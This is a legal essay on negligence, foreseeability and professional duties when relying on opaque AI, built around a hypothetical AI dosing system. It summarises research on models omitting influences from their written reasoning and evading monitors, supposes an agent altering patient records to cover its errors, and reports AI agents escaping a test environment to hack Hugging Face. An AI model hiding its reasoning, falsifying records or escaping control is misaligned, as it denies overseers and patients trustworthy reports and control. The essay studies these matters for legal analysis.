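Even a reader with plenty of time may not learn how a model reached its answer, because the written reasoning can leave out what produced it. Researchers test for such omissions by planting an influence whose effect they can measure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written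 reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers can't take length as a sign that the reasoning is complete.

Suppose that in the dosing case, the family doctor mentions a suspected liver problem in a referral note, and this tips the system toward the unusual dose. If the system behaved like those models, it might well use its 60 pages to justify the dose from the blood results and never mention the remark. The doctor checking those pages could verify every blood result without learning that the recommendation depended on an unconfirmed suspicion.

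How often a model's stated reasoning proves unfaithful depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one thing is bigger than another and then the reverse, without planting anything to influence the answers. They looked for models that answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did this in 13 percent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in only 0.04 percent. The same Claude model looks almost faultless on this test, though it looks unreliable on the test that plants influences. A contradiction between two answers is a much cruder fault than an omitted influence, and a user could find it by asking both questions.

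Later in 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated this kind of hint experiment with harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The models now had to work through the hint in writing to exploit it, and their reasoning revealed that they were doing so. Models could learn to hide this, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

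All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and none involved an expert reading the output to make a real decision, so they give no error rate for a current medical system. Still, the Google DeepMind result suggests that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the system needed it to reach the answer, which may be true of an unusual dose that depends on a long calculation. But the doctor can't tell from the 60 pages which passages the system used to reach the answer and which it added afterwards to justify the result.

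## Foreseeable harm in negligence law

People who suffer harm through someone else's carelessness usually sue in negligence. In the United States, a claimant must prove five things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it by acting less carefully than a reasonable person would have, the breach in fact caused the harm, the connection was close enough for liability to be fair (proximate cause), and the claimant was injured. English courts require much the same. If the patient's family in the dosing case sues the company that developed the system, the company will probably reply that nobody could have known the system would recommend that dose for that patient.

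### Where US courts ask about foreseeability

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that US state courts ask about foreseeability at three of these stages: duty, breach and proximate cause.

Judges decide whether a duty exists, and a judge who finds none can end the case before any jury hears it. Law professor Jonathan Cardi reviewed the case law of every US jurisdiction for a 2011 study and found that most courts look closely at the particular claimant's injury or risk when deciding duty. A handful ask only whether the defendant's conduct created some general range of danger. Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped foreseeability from the duty question because judges often misused it when deciding duty and because it depends on facts, which juries are supposed to assess.

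The disagreement goes back to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A guard accidentally knocked down a passenger's package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was some distance away. Judge Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railroad owed Palsgraf no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone in her position. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a general duty of care and that a jury should consider foreseeability under proximate cause. An AI developer would much prefer Cardozo's approach, which allows it to win without a trial.

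At the breach stage, jurors consider how likely harm was, how bad it could have been and what precautions were available, from the standpoint of a reasonable person at the time. The exact injury doesn't matter. In one of Cardi's examples, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers, though they will owe very different damages.

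To decide proximate cause, jurors ask whether the injury was of the same general kind as the danger that made the conduct careless. A claimant can lose because the type of injury was unforeseeable, because the claimant was far outside the danger zone, or because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. The last ground gives AI developers some help, because a jury could well see an AI system's strange reasoning as an unexpected chain of events.

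### The developer's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A defendant is liable in negligence only for foreseeable harm.
2. Nobody could have foreseen what this system would do.
3. So the defendant is not liable.

Several scholars have made roughly this argument. Bathaee, for example, claims that foreseeability fails for black boxes. Abungu also cites Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, who think that when a system learns and adapts on its own, its developers cannot know which precautions or tests would be enough.

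The premise about foreseeable harm is broadly right for negligence, though strict liability works differently. But like Bathaee's version, it concerns kinds of harm, while the second premise concerns particular outputs. Two decisions commonly taught to British law students show how much the difference matters.

In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, received assurances that the oil would not burn on water, and let the men start again. Molten metal then set light to floating cotton waste, the oil caught fire, and the wharf burned. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from Australia, held that the company operating the ship did not have to pay for the fire. The trial judge had found that the company could not reasonably have known that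 the oil would burn. It could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but the Privy Council treated fire as a different kind of damage.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) had the opposite outcome. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded. Hughes, who was eight, was badly burned. Nobody would have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords still held the Lord Advocate, who represented the Post Office, liable because anyone could have predicted that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned.

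A developer who shows only that its system caused a familiar kind of harm in a bizarre way therefore has no better defence than the Post Office had. For example, wrong doses have always put patients at risk, and a system that recommends doses can obviously recommend a wrong one.

However, no rule fixes how broadly to describe a kind of harm. The Post Office wanted the judges to treat the harm as an explosion, and the boy's lawyers wanted them to treat it as burns. Abungu expects the same dispute over AI, and cites Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, who say it is unclear how courts will settle it.

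Whether harm counts as foreseeable also depends on the evidence the parties present. In 1961 the harbour fire was held to be unforeseeable. The owners of two ships damaged in the fire brought their own case, and in 1966 the Privy Council held that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small but real risk of fire. Since there was no good reason to let the oil out, the operator should not have ignored even a small risk. In the earlier case, the wharf's owners had a reason not to argue that fire was foreseeable, because their own welding would then have been careless too, and at the time that would have defeated their claim.

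### Errors that nobody can name in advance

If hospitals use the dosing system 10,000 times, the developer should expect about 300 wrong recommendations from its 3 percent error rate, though it cannot identify any of them in advance. Because that rate comes from a short record, the real total could be anywhere from roughly 100 to 900. Even at the low end, the chance of no errors in 10,000 uses is practically zero. Life insurers can similarly predict fairly accurately how many of their customers will die next year, but not which ones.

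So the developer could foresee that some patients would get wrong doses and that some of them would be harmed. But whether it was negligent also depends on what it should have done about the errors it expected. Specialists would make about 1,000 errors in the same 10,000 cases, so a company that reduces the number to 300 may have acted very reasonably.

American judges often approach that question with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

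B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Nobody has to know who the victim will be.

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 recommendations are unusual doses, that 100 of those are wrong, and that ten of the wrong ones would cause injuries costing $500,000 each. The expected loss is $5 million, or $10,000 for each unusual dose. If a pharmacist can review an unusual dose for $200 and would catch one dangerous dose in five, each review prevents $2,000 in injuries on average. By Hand's formula, a company that left the review out of its instructions to hospitals would clearly have been careless. A fuller calculation would subtract the harm done when pharmacists change correct doses. These numbers are invented, but a developer could estimate the real ones by testing the system, without understanding how it reaches any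 particular answer.

### Abungu's argument that developers choose opacity

Abungu objects to the developer's argument on different grounds, claiming that AI systems are opaque and unpredictable because of choices their developers made, so the developers should not benefit from these traits.

The choices in question are "abstraction choices", in which engineers define a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Abungu borrows an example from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, in which the designers of a coffee machine treat water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and leave the source of the water to others. Developers of large neural networks do something similar when they set a mathematical goal and leave aside whether anyone can follow the rules that training finds. They could use decision trees or hand-written rules, which people can read, but they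 mostly don't because those perform worse. On this view, autonomy is also a choice. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers reward a system for good results and let it work out its own methods, so they give up being able to predict what it will do in every situation.

From this Abungu derives a proposal for US courts. It covers only claims against developers for personal injury caused by autonomous agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little or no human oversight. It has three parts:

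- Courts should keep the existing rules where they already favour claimants. Oregon, for example, effectively presumes foreseeability at the duty stage.
- Courts that examine the facts closely before they recognise a duty, as New York's do, should use a broad category instead. They should accept that an agent may foreseeably injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (acting against what people intended). States such as Iowa and Nebraska, which presume a duty but let policy reasons displace it, should allow this only in extraordinary situations, such as those involving national security.
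- Juries should go on deciding breach and proximate cause on the facts of each case, so that a careful developer can still win.

Abungu illustrates this with an AI agent that schedules a hospital's operations. It wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that the mistake came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win before trial. Under the proposal, a jury would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

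One objection is that an equally capable transparent system may not exist. Abungu largely concedes this by saying that developers reject readable alternatives because they are less accurate or harder to scale. Suppose the best readable dosing program were right 85 times in 100. Over 10,000 patients, it would make 1,500 mistakes, while the opaque system would make 300. A developer who chose the opaque system for its accuracy accepted its opacity, much as a surgeon who chooses the more effective operation accepts its particular complications. It is hard to see why that choice should count against the developer.

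The developer's original argument still fails despite this objection, because the company knew when it released the system that it could not predict the system's individual mistakes. It could have tested for longer, restricted the system to certain drugs or patients, or decided not to sell it. Someone who knowingly releases an unpredictable product has a reason to expect harm from it, whether or not a more predictable product was available. Abungu's conclusion about duty therefore seems sound, but the reasoning in *Hughes* supports it better than the argument from abstraction does.

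Abungu also answers the objection that AI companies may not have ignored the problem, since they spend heavily on interpretability, the study of what happens inside their models. Abungu replies that this work is a reaction to opacity and comes second to performance. Another objection is that every leading developer builds models this way, but courts have sometimes found a whole industry's customs careless. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to dropping foreseeability from duty because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability at the later stages, and that a broader duty might push developers towards general precautions such as more transparent models. The second reply depends on how good those models are.

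The proposal has a larger gap at proximate cause. Abungu says claimants can lose at that stage when harm happens through an unexpected chain of events, but the proposal leaves the stage to juries without changing their instructions. A developer that fails to persuade the judge that the accident was unforeseeable can make the same argument to the jury. The proposal also wouldn't help the family in the dosing case, because the dosing system only advises a doctor and so isn't an autonomous agent in Abungu's sense.

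### Who was in a position to foresee the harm

Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, wants courts to take a broad view of foreseeability at proximate cause, the stage that Abungu leaves alone. A developer would be liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Weil concedes that malicious misuse and complicated alignment failures make foreseeability very uncertain. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reaches a similar position through an economic analysis. Herbosch thinks negligence law needs refinements rather than an overhaul, and that it is enough if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. On foreseeability, the three mostly disagree about where in a lawsuit the broad test belongs.

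Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, is much less confident in existing law. People predict each other fairly well because they share a biology, a culture and common experiences, but their instincts fail when they apply them to machines that talk like people. Rane describes an image classifier that seemed very good at recognising wolves until researchers found that it was recognising the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A user who saw only its correct answers could not have predicted how it would classify a wolf on grass.

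The paradox in Rane's title is that ordinary users cannot foresee harmful AI behaviour, while developers, who could foresee much of it with enough time and money, currently have the least incentive to look. A developer that runs fewer tests learns about fewer dangers and can more easily say later that it didn't know about them.

Negligence depends on what the defendant should have known, so a company cannot escape liability by avoiding knowledge that any reasonable competitor would have found. But if no competitor looks either, a claimant will struggle to show what a reasonable company would have found. According to an essay in Noema, developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions. On that view, a company that ran the standard tests would probably not have to pay for an enormous scam carried out using its model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely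 to hold. That may be too pessimistic, since courts have found some industry customs careless, but a claimant needs much better evidence to challenge the practice of a whole industry.

Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour and that AI should not make decisions that could seriously harm people. Developers could rebut these presumptions by publishing analyses of how a model behaves and showing that independent testers had tried it on a representative range of real uses. This directly addresses the incentive problem, since a developer that never examined its model would have no evidence to offer. Companies would presumably resist the proposal, because later claimants could use the published evidence against them. The second presumption looks too strong for medicine, where nearly every useful decision could seriously harm someone.

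Foreseeability also varies with the defendant. Rane mentions the litigation over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in. The jury did not accept that this excused the company. In the dosing case, the doctor knew only that wrong doses are dangerous, but the developer could have measured how often the system is wrong when it recommends something unusual.

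### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

English courts have decided very few cases about AI. In its legal statement of July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, judges and academics, tries to say how the courts would approach such cases. According to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it. Six barristers wrote the statement.

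The statement does not bind any court. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that advised the authors, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it does not propose any reform. It may still carry weight. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

Overall, the Taskforce concludes that English law can deal with AI harms without a new liability regime. Contracts will settle most disputes between companies, and negligence will cover most of the rest. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the Taskforce as seeing "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI failures. An AI system is not a legal person, so courts have to find a responsible human or company.

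The Taskforce treats developers differently depending on what they make. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the Taskforce's example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The tool's developer may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to detect, and to cause harm. The dosing system fits this description almost exactly, and the difficulty of checking it would strengthen the case for a duty.

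The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build their products, is in a safer position. The Taskforce thinks it would probably owe no duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because such a model can be used in so many ways. If the dosing company had built its product on another firm's model, the family would probably have to sue the dosing company or the hospital. It makes sense to protect the developer when another company puts its model into a hospital without testing it. But protecting a developer that had neglected its own tests would give it a reason not to run them, which is the incentive Rane complains about.

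The Taskforce suggests that an application developer may be more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already issued updates to address risks. A&O Shearman notes that this seems to punish responsible behaviour, but expects developers' fear of being sued for failing to fix a known fault to outweigh that disincentive.

The Taskforce is firmest about systems acting on their own. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for such harm "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This differs slightly from the *Wagon Mound* test, which concerns the kind of damage rather than the kind of act. Suppose a hospital's AI agent, unprompted, altered patients' records to make its earlier recommendations look correct, and a patient then received a wrong dose. The developer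 could argue that this kind of act was unforeseeable, even though the damage was of a familiar kind. A court that followed *Hughes* closely would probably be unsympathetic to this argument, but the Taskforce's wording leaves room for it. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce accepts that courts may find it difficult to impose liability for highly autonomous systems without developing the law.

Developers have more protection from liability when someone deliberately misuses their system. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's comparison with knife manufacturers, who know that some customers will stab people but are not generally liable when they do. An AI developer would be in a similar position unless its system was obviously dangerous or it could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misusing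 an AI model could do far more damage than misusing a knife.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A California lawsuit will test some of these ideas. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

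Like Abungu's argument, this traces the harm to the company's choices, but it doesn't depend on whether a transparent model was available. The complaint also relies on what the company knew. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, and points out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". An unprecedented attack may still have caused a kind of harm that people had long expected.

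OpenAI has described the attack as a "warning shot". Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If every lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI can hardly say it was unforeseeable. But a judge may be reluctant to call OpenAI careless if its competitors were running the same risks in much the same way.

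California's case against OpenAI will not determine when a developer owes a duty to an injured person, because the state hasn't sued in negligence. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. The state also says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but only incidents that the company knew or should have known about before the attack bear on whether it could have foreseen the attack. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

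Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit's ten counts include common law negligence, so a judge may have to decide whether OpenAI owed a duty and to whom.

### A harm that nobody had considered

Sometimes the developer's argument is right. In the best-known English example, two men, Cecil Roe and Albert Woolley, were left permanently paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield in October 1947. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped into the anaesthetic through cracks too fine to see. The staff knew to look for visible cracks, but nobody in the profession realised there could be invisible ones until a textbook warned of them in 1951.

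In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) the Court of Appeal rejected the men's claims. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He also pointed out that if the staff had simply dyed the phenol dark blue, they would have seen any that got into an ampoule. They had no reason to do so in 1947, but a hospital that carried on in the old way after the warning would have been negligent.

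It is hard to give an example of an AI harm that nobody has thought of, because describing one requires thinking of it, and researchers have published long lists of possible harms. But being listed doesn't make a harm reasonably foreseeable. In the second *Wagon Mound* case, Lord Reid distinguished real risks from those that a reasonable person would brush aside as far-fetched.

Perhaps the nearest case is one in which the dosing system recommends a combination of dose and timing that no doctor has used, and the patient has a reaction that no pharmacologist has described. The family would say that any untried regimen can cause an unknown reaction, and that the developer should have limited the system to doses doctors had already tried. That precaution would work even if nobody knew how the reaction happens, whereas the blue dye was worth using only for someone who suspected invisible cracks.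 If the developer had set such limits and the reaction happened within them, the family would probably receive no damages, like Roe and Woolley. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce's view that when nobody is at fault and no defective physical product is involved, generally "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

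## The duty of professionals to check what they rely on

The family in the dosing case could also sue the doctor. A doctor clearly owes a patient a duty of care, and any doctor can foresee that a wrong dose may injure someone. The dispute would therefore be about the standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonable member of the profession in the circumstances. The family would argue that a careful doctor doesn't give an unusual dose based on 60 unchecked pages. The doctor would reply that nobody could have checked them in an hour.

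### What doctors, lawyers and directors have to check

English courts take their test for medical negligence from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered serious fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave him without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed at the time about relaxants, and the hospital won because a responsible body of medical opinion supported what it did. In *Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority* (1998), judges added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis (Legal Futures, *The evolving standard*). American courts traditionally asked what other doctors customarily do, but *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) notes that some now ask what a reasonable physician would do.

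Neither approach requires doctors to redo other people's work, and doctors act on laboratory results and scan reports every day. German courts let a doctor trust a specialist in another field unless there are evident reasons for doubt. But a colleague's advice doesn't excuse a doctor from professional standards. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of physicians' views on AI drug recommendations, one physician recalls testifying in a malpractice case against a doctor who had consulted a colleague and departed from professional guidelines. The patient was harmed, and the doctor was liable. The physician thought the same would apply to a doctor who took an AI tool's advice. On that view, the doctor in the dosing case could be liable if the patient is harmed, because an unusual dose may well depart from the guidelines.

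Lawyers have a stricter duty to check the cases they cite. Anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments are warranted. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing cases that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the lawyers were at fault for skipping a check that takes minutes.

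The American Bar Association's ethics committee took a more flexible view of other work in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do, and how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts and finding the summaries accurate. The committee would thus accept a good record in place of a check on every answer. The State Bar of California said in 2023 guidance that lawyers cannot delegate their professional judgment to generative AI. In England, the Civil Justice Council has consulted on whether lawyers should have to declare their use of AI in court documents, according to New Law Journal.

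Company directors have the lightest duty. A statute in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report. They must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care, but they don't have to understand the expert's reasoning.

Delaware's judges have limited this protection. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. The state's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, partly because they had no real report to rely on. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways to defeat the defence, such as showing that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

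The statute covers reports from officers, employees, board committees or "any other person". Since an AI system is not a legal person, directors who asked a chatbot themselves would probably have no protection. They would have a better claim if a carefully chosen consultant had used the same system and put its conclusions in a report.

An Australian judge was less forgiving in a 2011 case about the property group Centro. Its directors had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. Management and the auditors had missed the mistake too, but the judge held that the directors should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice it themselves.

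Professionals in all three fields may therefore rely on work they haven't checked if they chose its source sensibly and it contains no error that a competent reader should have caught. The doctor in the dosing case relied on a system that the hospital had chosen and that had a better record than specialists. The unusual dose was a warning sign, but the doctor had no quick way to tell whether it was a mistake.

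### Errors that more care would not catch

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that AI breaks the link between how careful users are and which errors they avoid. A negligence claim only makes sense if some level of care would have prevented the harm. With many machines, greater care does help. A person watching a self-driving car, for example, can see whether there is a dog in the road, because the car's vision system is built to do something that people already do well.

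Decision-support tools are often valuable because they find patterns that experts cannot. A doctor who gets a surprising recommendation from such a tool therefore cannot tell whether it is a mistake or a discovery, and Selbst concludes that the doctor has no principled basis for contradicting it. The only choice left to judge is the earlier decision to use the tool. If that decision was reasonable, blaming the doctor for an error nobody could detect "turns negligence into strict liability". AI could then reduce injuries while leaving the remaining victims without a claim against the user.

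Selbst allows for some exceptions. Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict deaths from pneumonia, and because it was readable, they noticed that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it probably arose because those patients sought help early and hospitals treated them urgently. A doctor who saw that rule and followed it anyway might be negligent. If the model had instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known whether to believe it. Experience with a tool can also help. Researchers who studied an AI system for detecting sepsis at Duke University's hospitals found that staff gradually developed their own sense of how to use it.

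Selbst's argument is somewhat weaker for systems that write out their reasoning. A doctor who reads that a dose assumes a weight of 90 kilograms can look at the patient and see that the assumption is wrong. The FDA similarly considers whether a doctor can independently review the basis of a recommendation when it decides which software to regulate as a medical device. Selbst's argument still applies to errors in steps that the doctor cannot assess. Even then, evidence about the kinds of case the system gets wrong can give the doctor a principled reason to override it without understanding its reasoning.

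### When overriding the system helps

Suppose the hospital has records for 1,000 patients, each of whom had one correct dose. The system was wrong for 30 of them and specialists were wrong for 100. In ten cases, the system and the specialists made the same mistake.

| | Specialists right | Specialists wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 880 | 90 |
| System wrong | 20 | 10 |

The system and the specialists disagreed in 110 cases. The system was right in 90 of these and the specialists in 20. A hospital that always followed the system would make 30 mistakes, compared with 100 if it always followed the specialists.

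A rule for overriding the system corrects some of its 20 avoidable mistakes, but also replaces some of its 90 correct doses with wrong ones. If it overrides *a* of the 20 and *b* of the 90, the hospital makes 30 − *a* + *b* mistakes, so the rule helps only if *a* is larger than *b*. Tossing a coin in every disagreement would, on average, correct ten mistakes and create 45, leaving 65. A doctor with good instincts might correct 15 of the 20 and wrongly override only 18 of the 90, which would leave 33 mistakes, three more than never overriding. Because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 4.5 to one in these disagreements, overriding helps only if the doctor is more than 4.5 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one.

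A simple rule based on the records could do better. Suppose patients with kidney disease account for 15 of the 20 cases in which only the specialists were right, and for five of the 90 in which only the system was right. If doctors followed the specialists for those patients and the system for everyone else, they would make 20 mistakes instead of 30, without reading the system's reasoning. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, suggest warning doctors about groups like this, but they think finding them would probably take a careful review by people outside the system.

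The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If each of the system's mistakes did three times as much damage as one of the specialists', the doctor who caught 15 of the system's mistakes and made 18 new ones would prevent much more harm than they caused.

### What a check is worth

Under Learned Hand's test, a precaution is required when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a wrong dose causes a loss of $1 million and the error rate is 3 percent, so the expected loss is $30,000 per patient. A check that catches half of the errors prevents $15,000 of that loss, and one that catches a tenth prevents $3,000. If either check takes a week of a specialist's time, which costs $8,000, and the patient can safely wait, the test requires the first check but not the second.

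As in the pharmacist example, these values leave out the errors a checker creates by changing correct doses. If a check catches 15 errors in 1,000 patients and creates ten, the net gain is five fewer errors, or $5,000 per patient, and the week is no longer worth paying for. A specialist who checks the system by working out the dose independently cannot catch the ten errors that specialists make too, so even a perfect comparison is worth at most $20,000 per patient.

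The duty to check therefore shrinks as the reasoning gets harder to check. This is uncomfortable, because a patient has a weaker claim against a doctor who relied on an obscure argument than against a doctor who relied on a sloppy one. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes the extreme case, in which a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours that people cannot see. The doctor's burden of checking its output then "effectively approaches infinity".

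However, Hand's test applies to each possible precaution separately, and there is usually more than one. A hospital that treats 1,000 such patients a year could pay $500,000 for a study of where the system goes wrong. If the study turned up the kidney rule, it would prevent ten mistakes a year and $10 million in harm. A hospital that skipped the study would look much more careless than a doctor who didn't spend a week on one patient's 60 pages. Hospitals also have months to prepare, while the doctor has an hour.

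Courts rarely make such calculations in malpractice cases, because they usually defer to professional practice. A well-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Ophthalmologists in Washington state had not tested a woman in her twenties and early thirties for glaucoma, and she lost much of her sight. The profession didn't routinely test people under 40, who had about a one in 25,000 chance of having the disease. The state's Supreme Court still found the doctors negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. If a patient's lawyer could show that some quick check reliably caught the dosing system's errors, the doctor might also lose, even if no other doctor used that check.

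### Liability for not using AI

Hand also wrote the classic opinion on professionals who fail to adopt new tools. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings that would have kept them in harbour. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

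The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies a similar idea to AI in its legal statement. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists three examples of professionals who might be liable:

- A radiologist doesn't use an affordable AI system that is extremely effective at finding tumours.
- An auditor doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review.
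- A solicitor doesn't tell a client that AI could help to review a large volume of documents.

A&O Shearman objects that if several tools can do a job properly, the professional should be free to choose between them. This is a fair objection for the solicitor, who only has to mention the option, but a weaker one for the radiologist, because a missed tumour can kill a patient.

The Taskforce also expects professionals who use AI to investigate a system before using it on client work, make sure that someone has tested it enough for the task, and be able to explain to clients in broad terms how it works, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. Anyone who fails to oversee its outputs "is likely to be found negligent". A hospital might therefore have to use the dosing system because it makes fewer mistakes than specialists, and then have specialists oversee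 it. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that these two demands are in tension, but that courts will probably keep asking what a responsible body of professionals would do.

They are easier to reconcile if oversight means monitoring the system's results and setting limits on its use, but they conflict if a doctor has to approve or reject each dose on its merits. Clyde & Co thinks that a claim against a doctor who reasonably relied on a wrong output would fail, and that the patient would have to seek compensation from the system's developer or supplier. An English patient may have another option, because hospitals owe a duty of care that they cannot pass to anyone else. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's view that an NHS trust could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe.

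In 2019, Froomkin and colleagues predicted this pressure and thought it would go too far. Once AI diagnoses better than doctors, they expect malpractice law to require its use. In states that judge doctors by reasonableness, this would happen almost as soon as the evidence is clear, unless the system is very expensive. In states that follow custom, it would happen once most specialists use the system. A doctor who overrides the system would then be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". Froomkin and colleagues say doctors should still reject absurd results and have a duty to step in when they believe a diagnosis is wrong. That advice is hard to follow in the dosing case, where a doctor who believes the system is wrong is usually mistaken.

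Froomkin and colleagues worry most about what happens after everyone relies on the system. Hospitals would train fewer specialists, and the records would contain only treatments that the system had recommended. If it kept making the same mistake, there would be no differently treated patients to compare against. This would undermine the override calculation, which needs specialists to keep recording what they would have done. Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the standard of care so that doctors must take a meaningful part in diagnosis, and they accept that this would be expensive. It could also harm patients if doctors wrongly overrode the system. A safer version would have specialists write down their own dose for a sample of patients before they see the system's. Htin recommends something similar for judges, who would enter their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score.

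Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, would set stricter limits on the duty to use AI. Berz argues that statistical superiority alone cannot oblige a doctor to adopt or rely on a system. The doctor's institution must also have endorsed the system, and the system must be transparent enough for the doctor to make an informed judgment about the patient. One of Berz's concerns is that a good average can hide systematic harm to minority groups. The kidney example shows that this can easily happen, but it also suggests a remedy other than transparency. Publishing results for each group would reveal the pattern, while an explanation of one patient's dose would not.

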